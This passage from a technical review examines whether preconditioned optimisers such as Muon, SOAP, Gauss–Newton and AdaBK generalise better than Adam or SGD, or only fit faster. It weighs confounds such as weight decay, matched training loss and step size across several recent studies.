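Buffelli and colleagues explain the stall as overfitting to each batch. They measured the loss on a batch before and after the update computed from it, and Gauss–Newton lowered that loss much more than Adam or SGD did, especially early on. The difference lasted for 80 passes, well after overall progress had stopped. If every update lowers the loss on its own batch while the loss on the full training set stays flat, the updates must be raising the loss on other batches by about as much. Also measuring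 each update on a second batch would show this directly, whereas a large drop on its own batch could just mean that the update is effective.

Their other explanation is that Gauss–Newton hardly changes the features the network computes. They tracked how similar each layer's outputs were to those at the start of training, and the matrix $JJ^\top$, which describes how a step on one example affects another. Both changed little under Gauss–Newton and considerably under Adam, even though the weights moved about as far with each optimiser. However, they also changed little under SGD, which ended with a lower training loss than Gauss–Newton on CIFAR-10, so a lack of feature learning can't be the whole reason for the stall.

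A bad starting region doesn't explain Gauss–Newton's higher loss either. When training used Adam for 50 passes and then switched to Gauss–Newton, the loss still levelled off higher than it would have with Adam alone. Switching the other way worked, and Adam continued to reduce the loss from the weights that Gauss–Newton had found.

Weight decay, tuned on validation data, had a minimal effect. The paper describes adding it to the loss as an L2 penalty, so decoupled decay might behave differently. Lower learning rates did not prevent the stall. Damping did slightly better than discarding small singular values, but remained behind Adam. This is weaker evidence against damping than it seems, because the method can damp only the least-squares problem within each layer, not the full curvature matrix. Wadia and colleagues found that moderate damping of the curvature matrix rescued a second-order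 method.

How Gauss–Newton generalises may also depend on which inverse it uses. Many matrices can be used in place of $J^+$ and still satisfy $JJ^+=I$. Buffelli and colleagues prove that they all give the same training loss throughout training, up to an error proportional to the learning rate, but they can lead to different weights. In the linear regression example with $x=(2,1)$ and $y=5$, the true pseudo-inverse is $(0.4,\,0.2)$, which leads to the weights $(2,1)$. The vector $(0.25,\,0.5)$ also satisfies the condition but leads to $(1.25,\,2.5)$, with the same training loss at every step and different predictions on new data. Their layer-by-layer inverse isn't in general the true pseudo-inverse of the whole network, and they accept that the standard version might generalise differently.

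An earlier full-batch study comes closer to a matched-loss test, because Gauss–Newton fitted the training data perfectly. In *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models*, Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate a teacher network on synthetic data. Gauss–Newton was always faster than gradient descent, but its solution generalised well only when training started from small random weights and took small steps. With small steps, the hidden layer sometimes learned better features than under gradient descent, even while the network predicted poorly because its output layer was not yet well fitted. The implicit bias of Gauss–Newton therefore depends on the step size and initial weights. Buffelli and colleagues tried both remedies in their deeper networks, but smaller steps did not help, and larger initial weights worked better than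 small ones.

Gauss–Newton has since worked much better on language models. *The Potential of Second-Order Optimization for LLMs* (Abreu, Vyas and colleagues, 2025) applied full Gauss–Newton preconditioning to transformers with up to 150 million parameters and needed 5.4 times fewer iterations than strong baselines such as SOAP and Muon. Exact curvature therefore does not inevitably cause the stall seen in reversible networks. But reaching a given loss in fewer iterations shows faster training, and does not establish whether the resulting model would generalise better at equal training loss.

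### Repeating the data until models overfit

An experimenter can also remove speed from the comparison by fixing a small dataset, letting each optimiser make as many passes as it needs, and comparing the lowest test loss each one reaches. In the invented table, these losses are 0.75 for the fast optimiser and 0.71 for the slow one, and more passes would not lower the fast optimiser's figure.

A lower minimum also implies a win in at least one matched-loss comparison. The slow optimiser reaches 0.71 at a training loss of 0.40. The fast optimiser never gets below 0.75 at any training loss, so it must do worse at 0.40 too, as long as its run passes through that value. (For an experiment, the test loss used to pick the stopping point should come from validation data, with a separate test set for the final score.)

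This design has its own weakness. Without weight decay, the minimum depends on early stopping, which could reverse the ranking of gradient descent and natural gradient in linear regression. With weight decay, the result depends heavily on the coefficient, and the coefficients people carry over from one-pass training are far too small.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured how much too small the usual weight decay of 0.1 is when data is limited. They trained on 200 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute. With AdamW and the usual decay, a 300-million-parameter model began to overfit after enough passes over the data. Even with the number of passes and the learning rate tuned for each model size, a 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than a 600-million-parameter one.

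They then tuned the decay as well, and searched until no change to any one setting lowered the loss:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Passes | Decay coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, validation loss fell with each increase in model size. The best coefficient for the two largest models was over 30 times the usual value. Someone comparing two model sizes at a decay of 0.1 would have concluded that the larger one generalises worse, and a comparison of two optimisers could go wrong in the same way.

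The factor of 30 exaggerates how unusual the decay is. Assuming the code multiplies the coefficient by the learning rate, the four models shrink their weights by 0.24% to 0.48% per step at the peak learning rate. When Frans and colleagues tuned Adam for one-pass training, the figure was about 0.1%. By this measure, the best decay on repeated data is roughly two to five times the best decay on fresh data. (Batch size and run length affect the figure too, so this is a rough comparison.)

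It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from limiting overfitting and how much from larger relative steps. For scale-invariant weights in equilibrium, raising the weight decay coefficient from 0.1 to 1.6 at the same learning rate quadruples the relative step. Tuning the learning rate compensates for some of this difference, but the matching procedure of the previous section would separate the two effects properly.

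Several other results link heavy weight decay to repeated data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* has the cleanest design, because its one-pass and 96-pass runs processed the same total number of tokens and differed only in repetition. When data was repeated, removing decay made validation loss and benchmark scores much worse for ordinary language models, which predict the next word, but hardly affected diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly masked words. The value of decay therefore depends on the training objective as well as on repetition.

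A finer sweep in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) shows that the best weight decay rises with the number of passes over the data, up to 1.6 for a model with only 30 million parameters. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) adds an overfitting penalty to the usual formula that predicts loss from model size and data. A single fitted coefficient sets the strength of the penalty, and a weight decay of 1.0 reduced that coefficient by about 70%.

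The same formula would be useful for comparing optimisers. Fitting it separately to each one would capture differences in performance on fresh data in the ordinary terms and differences in overfitting in the penalty. The separation would be imperfect, because a faster optimiser fits more of the data in each pass and so may start to overfit after fewer passes. That could make its penalty coefficient look worse even if its implicit bias were the same.

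### Muon in the NanoGPT Slowrun

The most prominent optimiser comparison on repeated text comes from a public contest, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026). Entrants train on a fixed set of 100 million tokens and try to reach the lowest validation loss. One track allows 15 minutes on a single eight-GPU machine, another allows an hour on the same hardware, and a third has almost no limit. In the better-known speedruns, by contrast, data is plentiful and the shortest time wins.

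Q Labs built the starting entry in stages. They first compared popular optimisers over multiple passes and found that Muon did better than AdamW, SOAP and MAGMA. They then made the model larger and ran into the same problem as Kim and colleagues, as a model with 1.4 billion parameters beat one with 2.7 billion. With heavy weight decay, the larger model did better, and dropout improved it further. The final model used Muon with a weight decay of 1.6 and dropout of 0.1, and reached a validation loss of 3.402.

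This result doesn't establish that Muon regularises better than AdamW, although it comes from repeated data, where an optimiser has room to regularise. The comparison between optimisers came before the step that introduced heavy decay, and the published account doesn't give the decay that each optimiser used. If they all had the same coefficient, it probably suited some better than others. In Frans and colleagues' one-pass experiments, the best coefficient for Adam was ten times that for Muon, so a shared value near Muon's optimum would have left AdamW with too little decay. If each optimiser had its own tuned value, the result would be stronger evidence, but Muon's lead could still depend on decay.

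The final entry is also inconclusive, because there is no published AdamW or SOAP run with a decay of 1.6 and dropout to compare it with. Even that comparison would be unequal, because decay limits a different norm of the weights under each optimiser.

Faster fitting is just as hard to rule out. The account gives no training losses, and "multiple epochs" could mean anything from two passes to dozens. The number of passes matters a great deal. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same company, reports training a 1.8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens. One pass gave a validation loss of 3.802 and four passes gave 3.365. A model at that stage still gains a lot from more training, so a comparison of optimisers after a few passes would mostly reflect fitting speed.

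Even the contest's measure of data efficiency includes speed. The score is the number of tokens a reference recipe called nanochat needs to reach a model's validation loss, divided by 100 million. The one-pass model, with a loss of 3.802, scores about 2.3. Because it saw each token only once, there was no memorised text for a regulariser to act on, so the extra efficiency must come from a model or training method that learns more from each token the first time. A high score from an optimiser could likewise reflect faster learning rather than regularisation.

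The settings in *q0* also show how strongly decay can act in this kind of training. Muon's peak learning rate is 0.01 and its peak decay is 1.3. If the code multiplies them, decay removes 1.3% of each weight per step at the peak. A pass takes about 190 steps with the larger batches, so at that rate a weight that received no other updates would lose 92% of its size over one pass. The models in the paper's main baseline make 32 passes. Almost nothing of the early weights would remain unless later updates kept restoring it, so switching decay off would change the whole course of training. Mandal and colleagues use Muon for the hidden matrices throughout, with AdamW for the other parameters, and don't compare optimisers.

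A version of the Slowrun that could separate the effects would use its smaller model of 300 million parameters, which needs little enough compute to train many times. The learning rate, decay, dropout and number of passes would be tuned separately for Muon, AdamW and SOAP. A second set of runs would have no decay or dropout. Logging the training loss throughout would show whether Muon has a lower validation loss than the others at equal training loss, and whether that holds without decay.

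The scores would have to come from single models. Many of the contest's best results average the predictions of several models, which changes the best amount of decay. Kim and colleagues found that averaging many models works best when each one trains for more passes over the data, and with less decay, than would be best for it alone, presumably because averaging cancels some of the overfitting. Optimisers could therefore rank differently when models are averaged, and that comparison would need its own tuning.

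A similar dispute about training objectives shows how much a missing round of tuning can matter. On limited data, diffusion language models had beaten ordinary ones when both used identical hyperparameters, and researchers suggested that the random masking acts as a regulariser. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both. The diffusion models improved substantially, but both kinds of model ended with similar validation losses at every size tested. Most of the apparent advantage had come from giving the ordinary models too little decay. Muon's lead in the Slowrun might survive similar tuning of weight decay, but nobody has published runs that test this.

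## The reported generalisation gains and how well they were isolated

Many papers report that models trained with a preconditioned optimiser performed better on new data. Four questions help to judge how much of the gain comes from the preconditioner. Did the experimenters tune weight decay for every optimiser, or remove it? Did they compare models at the same training loss? Did they match the relative steps? Did the training data repeat? If the data did not repeat, only transfer and robustness are left to compare.

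### Muon on corrupted images and text

The broadest recent claim for Muon comes from Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They trained two image classifiers on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 for 100 passes and a small vision transformer (ViT-S) for 300. They also trained two language models on web text, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and GPT-2 Medium with 354 million. They then tested the classifiers on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, to ordinary images. For the language models they added typing errors to held-out text and measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, where lower is better:

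| | Adam | SGD | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, accuracy on ImageNet-C | 28.49% | 31.85% | 32.17% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on ImageNet-C | 54.12% | 49.22% | 55.84% |
| GPT-2, perplexity on corrupted text | 39.70 | – | 37.89 |
| GPT-2 Medium, perplexity on corrupted text | 33.64 | – | 31.92 |

Muon came first with all four models. Its lead over SGD on the ResNet-18 was small and came mostly from images with added noise. On blurred images, Muon was slightly behind SGD.

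According to the appendix, Ruan and colleagues handled weight decay differently for each kind of model. They used none for the language models. For ViT-S, they searched over decay and learning rate together, separately for each optimiser. For ResNet-18, they fixed the coefficient at 0.0001 for all three optimisers. If SGD worked best at a learning rate of 0.1 and Adam at 0.001, decay would shrink SGD's weights 100 times as fast as Adam's. That might partly explain why Adam came last on ResNet-18. It can't explain the language results and is unlikely to explain the ViT-S results.

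Faster fitting is much harder to rule out. Ruan and colleagues gave every optimiser the same training budget, and their robustness tables contain only the scores on corrupted inputs. Muon's lead in loss on corrupted text is 0.047 for GPT-2 and 0.052 for GPT-2 Medium, but it often leads by at least that much on clean text. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* reports a lead over AdamW of between 0.03 and 0.20 for models with 60 million parameters. So the GPT-2 trained with Muon may simply be better at predicting text, and no more robust to typing errors than the one trained with Adam. The same may be true of the image classifiers, since a network that recognises more clean images will usually recognise more corrupted ones. A better test of robustness would compare the drop from clean to corrupted inputs or, better still, compare checkpoints with the same clean loss.

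The transfer tests have the same limitation. Ruan and colleagues froze the image networks and trained a linear classifier on top for four new tasks. Muon beat the runner-up by 0.1 to 1.7 points in all eight combinations of network and task. Its clearest leads were on a flower dataset (1.1 and 1.3 points), while its leads on satellite images were smaller than the variation between seeds. The team also fine-tuned the language models with Adam on three instruction datasets. Pretraining with Muon lowered the final perplexity by 4–12% for GPT-2 and by 2–3% for GPT-2 Medium, though the larger model had only a single run.

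### Margins and effective ranks inside the networks

Ruan and colleagues also looked for differences inside the trained networks. The first measure is the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score. In the final layer of ViT-S it averaged 3.29 for Muon, 3.13 for Adam and 2.74 for SGD, which is also the order of their accuracy on ImageNet-C. (The main text describes these as margins on corrupted data, while the appendix describes them as margins on clean data.)

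A raw margin is a weak measure of robustness, though. Multiplying the final layer of Adam's network by 1.05 would raise its margin to 3.29 without changing any predictions. Weight decay affects the scale of that layer's weights, and its coefficient may have differed between the optimisers.

The second measure is the effective rank of the hidden states, the vectors that a layer produces for different inputs. Averaged over the layers of ViT-S, it was 6.88 for Muon, 3.39 for SGD and 1.86 for Adam. Ruan and colleagues link a higher effective rank to better transfer, but their results don't support this link well. The ViT-S trained with SGD had nearly twice the effective rank of the one trained with Adam, but transferred worse on three of the four tasks, by more than four points on one of them.

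A low effective rank also doesn't mean that a layer uses only a few directions. If one direction has 90% of the squared singular values and 99 others share the rest equally, the effective rank is only 2.2. The difference between optimisers was also smaller in the larger model, with Muon's effective rank 44% above Adam's in GPT-2 and 5% above it in GPT-2 Medium.

### A theorem at matched loss

Ruan and colleagues compare optimisers at equal training budgets in their experiments but at equal training loss in their theorem, so the theorem does concern implicit bias. It covers a linear classifier whose classes form $m$ blocks of $n$ classes each, where one block might be breeds of dog. Every input has a part of strength $a$ that it shares with its block and a part of strength $b$ that is unique to its class. The weights start at zero, and training uses tiny steps without momentum or weight decay.

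Let $u$ be the correct class's lead over the others in its block, and $q$ its lead over classes in other blocks. The loss is then

$$\log\big(1+(n-1)e^{-u}+n(m-1)e^{-q}\big),\qquad q=\frac{(n-1)+\rho}{n}\,u ,$$

where the ratio $\rho$ depends on the optimiser. For Muon it is $\sqrt{1+a^2n/b^2}$ and for Adam, simplified to sign descent, it is $1+an/b$. For gradient descent it changes during training. With ten blocks of ten classes and $a=b$, these formulas give the following values when the loss reaches 0.5:

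| | Lead within the block, $u$ | Lead over other blocks, $q$ | Effective rank of the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 4.2 | 5.2 | 54 |
| Gradient descent | 3.3 | 5.7 | 18 |
| Adam | 3.0 | 6.1 | 14 |

The closest rival is always in the same block, so the margin is $u$, and Muon has the largest margin. Ruan and colleagues prove that for large $m$ and $n$, Muon beats Adam on both margin and effective rank at every loss. It also beats gradient descent until the loss becomes extremely small.

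But Muon has the smallest lead over other blocks, because at a fixed loss $u$ can be larger only if $q$ is smaller. A classifier trained with Muon should therefore be better at telling a retriever from a beagle in a corrupted image, but worse at telling a dog from a truck. Testing for this pattern on ImageNet-C, at equal clean loss, would connect the theorem to the experiments much better than reporting another average over all the corruptions.

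### AdamW overtakes Muon after fine-tuning

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* found the opposite result when pretraining data are plentiful. It studied nearly 600 pretrained models with 30 to 600 million parameters, trained on 5 to 2,560 tokens per parameter. About 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

The experimenters fine-tuned these models on four datasets at many learning rates, and measured two losses each time. The loss on the new task shows what the model learned, and the loss on pretraining text shows what it forgot. One optimiser wins if its models reach better combinations of the two. Muon had the lower pretraining loss at every model size and data budget, but AdamW won after fine-tuning once the budget was large enough. These are the smallest budgets, in tokens per parameter, at which AdamW came out ahead:

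| Parameters | Alpaca (instructions) | GSM8K (school maths) | MusicPile (music) | StackMathQA (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 160 | 80 | 640 | 320 |
| 60 million | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| 100 million | 80 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| 300 million | 40 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 600 million | 20 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

For the largest models, AdamW was ahead on all four datasets by the compute-optimal budget, even though the comparison slightly favoured Muon, whose models could use the better of two fine-tuning optimisers. Mixing pretraining text into the fine-tuning data moved some crossovers to larger budgets but did not remove them.

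This is hard to reconcile with Ruan and colleagues' results. The fine-tuning study classes their setup as limited-data, where Muon should win. But their GPT-2 Medium was trained on at least 40 tokens per parameter, which is at or past the crossovers for 300-million-parameter models, and Muon still won on Alpaca. One possible reason is that Ruan and colleagues measured only learning, not forgetting. Another is that they pretrained without weight decay, while the fine-tuning study used a coefficient of 0.1 for both optimisers throughout.

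A fixed coefficient also makes the trend with model size harder to interpret. The best learning rates for the 600-million-parameter models were 0.0025 for AdamW and 0.014 for Muon. If both optimisers multiply decay by the learning rate, decay shrank Muon's weights 5.6 times as fast per step as AdamW's. In the 60-million-parameter models with 10 tokens per parameter, it shrank AdamW's weights four times as fast as Muon's. The relative strength of decay therefore changed as the models grew, and so did the crossover. Decay is less likely to explain the reversal within one model size, because the two learning rates for the 60-million-parameter models stayed within a factor of two of each other from 20 tokens per parameter upwards. Repeating those runs without decay would show whether it caused the reversal.

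### How far the margin-to-spread ratio explains the reversal

The study's explanation uses the margin-to-spread ratio (MSR). For one prediction, this is the correct token's score minus the average wrong score, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong scores. If the correct token scores 12 and the wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 3, the MSR is 4. The MSR improves on the raw margin because rescaling all the scores leaves it unchanged. Fine-tuning disturbs the scores, and a prediction with a high MSR should withstand more disturbance.

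The supporting theorem concerns a matrix $W$ that stores $N$ random facts in $d$ dimensions, where $\gamma=N/d$ stands in for the amount of data. Both methods take one step from zero. Gradient descent's weights are proportional to the negative gradient $G$, and Muon's are $G$ with its singular values set to one. The average margin is $\langle W,G\rangle/(N-1)$. For weights of a given Frobenius norm, this is largest when $W$ points along $G$, so gradient descent always has the larger average margin. With many facts, $G$ resembles a matrix of random numbers, and setting its singular values to one makes Muon's average margin about 15% smaller than gradient descent's.

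Muon's advantage is that its wrong scores spread less. Gradient descent's spread is larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{(\gamma+2)/\gamma}$, which is 1.41 at $\gamma=2$ and 1.05 at $\gamma=20$. As the facts accumulate, Muon loses this advantage but still pays for the smaller margin. The ratio of gradient descent's MSR to Muon's is approximately

$$\frac{3\pi}{8}\Big(1-\frac{0.9}{\gamma}\Big),$$

which rises towards 1.18. In simulations it passed 1 near $\gamma=5$, and the trend persisted over 10,000 steps.

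In the language models, too, Muon had a higher MSR than AdamW at small budgets and a lower one at large budgets. Across 72 checkpoints, the MSR correlated strongly (0.83) with how much random noise in its weights a model could tolerate.

The MSR still explains less than these results suggest. The theorem is about gradient descent, not AdamW. When the experimenters replaced gradient descent with sign descent, which matches Adam's first step, the ratio reached only 0.93 at the largest $\gamma$ they tried, so Muon stayed ahead. More seriously, AdamW's models tolerated more noise in their weights than Muon's at every budget, even where Muon had the higher MSR. The MSR is therefore a better guide to how robustness varies among models trained with the same optimiser than to which of two optimisers gives the more robust model.

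The study also offers a simpler explanation that doesn't rely on the MSR. Muon's models start with a lower loss, but a given disturbance damages them more. This initial advantage is larger than the extra damage at small budgets but smaller at large ones. Why Muon's models are more fragile remains unexplained.

Muon-pretrained models may fine-tune worse because Muon fits the pretraining data faster. The study cites Springer and colleagues (2025), who found that longer pretraining makes language models harder to fine-tune. If Muon gets further in the same number of tokens, its models may reach this stage sooner. A fair test would compare a Muon model with an AdamW model that trained on more tokens and reached the same pretraining loss. The study's models cover enough training budgets to attempt this without new pretraining. If the AdamW model still fine-tuned better, the difference would come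 from the optimiser's effect on the solution rather than from faster fitting. This would also differ from the Qwen3-8B result, where Muon was used for fine-tuning and AdamW's role in pretraining was not in question.

### SOAP and Muon on models of atoms

Better evidence for a preconditioned method on repeated data comes from chemistry. Harari, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Adam*, trained interatomic potentials, networks that predict the energy of a group of atoms. The slope of the predicted energy gives the force on each atom. They modelled liquid water with one type of network and CDP, a solid that conducts protons, with another. Besides AdamW, Muon and SOAP, they tested SOAP-Muon, which evens out the singular values of SOAP's update. These are the average errors on test data, in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom for energy and per ångström for force:

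| | AdamW | Muon | SOAP | SOAP-Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDP, energy | 0.628 | 0.581 | 0.569 | 0.582 |
| CDP, force | 32.2 | 29.6 | 29.6 | 27.8 |
| Water, energy | 0.773 | 1.53 | 0.604 | 0.590 |
| Water, force | 25.7 | 26.6 | 20.9 | 21.0 |

SOAP beat AdamW on both CDP and water. Muon helped on CDP but doubled the energy error on water. Harari and colleagues suspect the orthogonalisation step, since SOAP-Muon was also unstable on water until they tuned it further. Muon may also have done worse because they used the same learning rate and decay coefficient for the matrices it trained and the parameters Adam trained.

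Weight decay probably doesn't explain SOAP's lead. Harari and colleagues tried four weight decay coefficients, including zero, for every optimiser. On each of the two systems, AdamW and SOAP ended up with the same learning rate and decay. Their steps were probably similar in size too, because rotating an update doesn't change its length, though nobody measured step size relative to the weights.

Harari and colleagues report no training losses, so it is again unclear how well each model fitted the training data. AdamW had plenty of time, since training ran for up to 1,000 passes on CDP and 2,000 on water, with early stopping. But SOAP reached AdamW's best validation error on forces in about a fifth of the computing hours. AdamW may have stalled at a higher training loss, in which case SOAP's advantage is better optimisation.

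One would expect a regulariser to help most when labels are scarce, and on CDP SOAP did. Its force error was 8% below AdamW's with all the force labels and 27% below it with 5% of them. With 5% of the labels, a simulation based on AdamW's model broke down almost at once, while one based on SOAP-Muon's stayed stable and gave a realistic rate of proton movement. On water, however, SOAP's 19% advantage had disappeared by the time only 5% of the force labels remained, though SOAP led again when there were none.

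### Earlier gains in vision

Similar gains predate Muon. In 2023, *A General Regret Bound of Preconditioned Gradient Method for DNN Training* (Yong, Sun and Zhang) introduced AdaBK, which preconditions each layer with two small matrices built from its inputs and output gradients, much as K-FAC does. Adding it to SGD with momentum raised test accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.7 to 4.2 points across five networks. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.31% to 77.62%. The gains were smaller on the newer Swin transformer, at 0.6 and 0.1 points over AdamW for the two sizes tested.

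After preconditioning, AdaBK rescales the update to the length of the original gradient, so $P$ changes only the update's direction. Later comparisons could copy this rescaling, which removes the most obvious difference in step size between runs with and without preconditioning. The relative steps still don't match exactly, because the weights and gradients of the two runs can drift apart.

Yong and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of every optimiser on CIFAR. On ImageNet they gave AdaBK the settings of the optimiser it modified, which if anything put AdaBK at a disadvantage. Their curves show that AdaBK also fitted the training data faster, and for CIFAR-100 they plot the training loss only for the first 60 of 200 epochs. The accuracy gains are real, but the published curves don't show how much of them would remain at equal training loss.

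Their CIFAR-100 results also show how much the step size can matter. For ResNet-18, SGD reached 77.20% and K-FAC 78.25%, but Shampoo only 71.81%. AdaGrad, which has a diagonal preconditioner, did about as badly, at 71.55%. AdaGrad and the original Shampoo both add up past gradients without discounting older ones, so their steps keep shrinking. Shampoo's steps had probably become too small, so its result alone is not good evidence that matrix preconditioners generalise badly.

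### The answers side by side

The table adds four earlier results to the ones above. "Not reported" means that the published account doesn't answer the question.

| Reported gain | Decay tuned or removed for every optimiser? | Training loss matched? | Relative steps matched? | Data repeated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC over SGD, CIFAR | Both | No, but the plotted runs reached 100% training accuracy | No | Yes |
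| SGD over spectral descent, routing task | None listed | Yes | Not reported | Yes |
| Muon over AdamW, Slowrun | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| Muon over AdamW, fine-tuning Qwen3-8B | Not reported | Not reported, but validation loss nearly equal | Not reported | No |
| Muon over Adam and SGD, corrupted images | Tuned for ViT-S, fixed for ResNet-18 | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
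| Muon over Adam, corrupted text | Removed | Not reported | Not reported | Little, if at all |
| AdamW over Muon, after fine-tuning | No, fixed at 0.1 | No, Muon's was lower in pretraining | Not reported | Apparently not |
| SOAP over AdamW, interatomic potentials | Tuned | Not reported | Not reported | Yes |
| AdaBK over SGD and AdamW, images | Tuned on CIFAR, copied on ImageNet | No | Only the length of the update | Yes |

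Weight decay is the best controlled of the three confounds. Most of these experimenters tuned it or left it out, and where they did, preconditioned optimisers usually kept some advantage. The main exception is K-FAC on CIFAR, where the gains depended heavily on decay. Training loss was less well controlled. The only comparison with matched loss and no decay is the routing task, a toy problem on which SGD did better.

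Very few papers report relative steps (the norm of the update divided by the norm of the weights), although these would be the easiest measurements to supply. Logging both norms takes almost no effort and would let readers check the other papers' results. Publishing the training loss beside each test score would take even less effort.

### Whether to choose an optimiser for its solutions

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions and We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers pay too much attention to how fast optimisers are. In a convex problem with a single minimum, working optimisers differ only in speed. But a deep network has many solutions, and the optimiser influences which one training finds. They conclude that the field should study the biases of existing optimisers and design new optimisers to produce solutions with particular properties.

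The first half of this argument is sound, since it can be proved for linear regression and the routing task shows it in a small network. The recommendation is more debatable. The best objection is that an optimiser's bias varies too much between settings to guide the choice. Choosing Muon for its transferable features would have been right for a 60-million-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, but wrong at 320 tokens per parameter. SOAP's advantage grew as labels became scarcer on CDP but vanished on water. An explicit term in the loss is easier to control, because its coefficient can be adjusted or set to zero. SASSHA's sharpness penalty is one example. Reweighting the loss towards rare classes is another, and it helped those classes more than Muon did.

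Supporters of the proposal can reply that an explicit term requires knowing how to specify the desired property. Reweighting needs labels for the rare groups, and nobody has a formula for "easy to fine-tune". The MSR is a candidate, but it fails to predict which optimiser's models are more robust. An optimiser could produce the desired property without anyone having to define it.

That reply supports comparing optimisers on the model's eventual use, at the planned scale, and not only on training speed. Choosing by pretraining loss alone would have meant picking Muon in every comparison in the fine-tuning study, including all those that AdamW went on to win. The reply doesn't justify choosing an optimiser by its reputation for finding a certain kind of solution.
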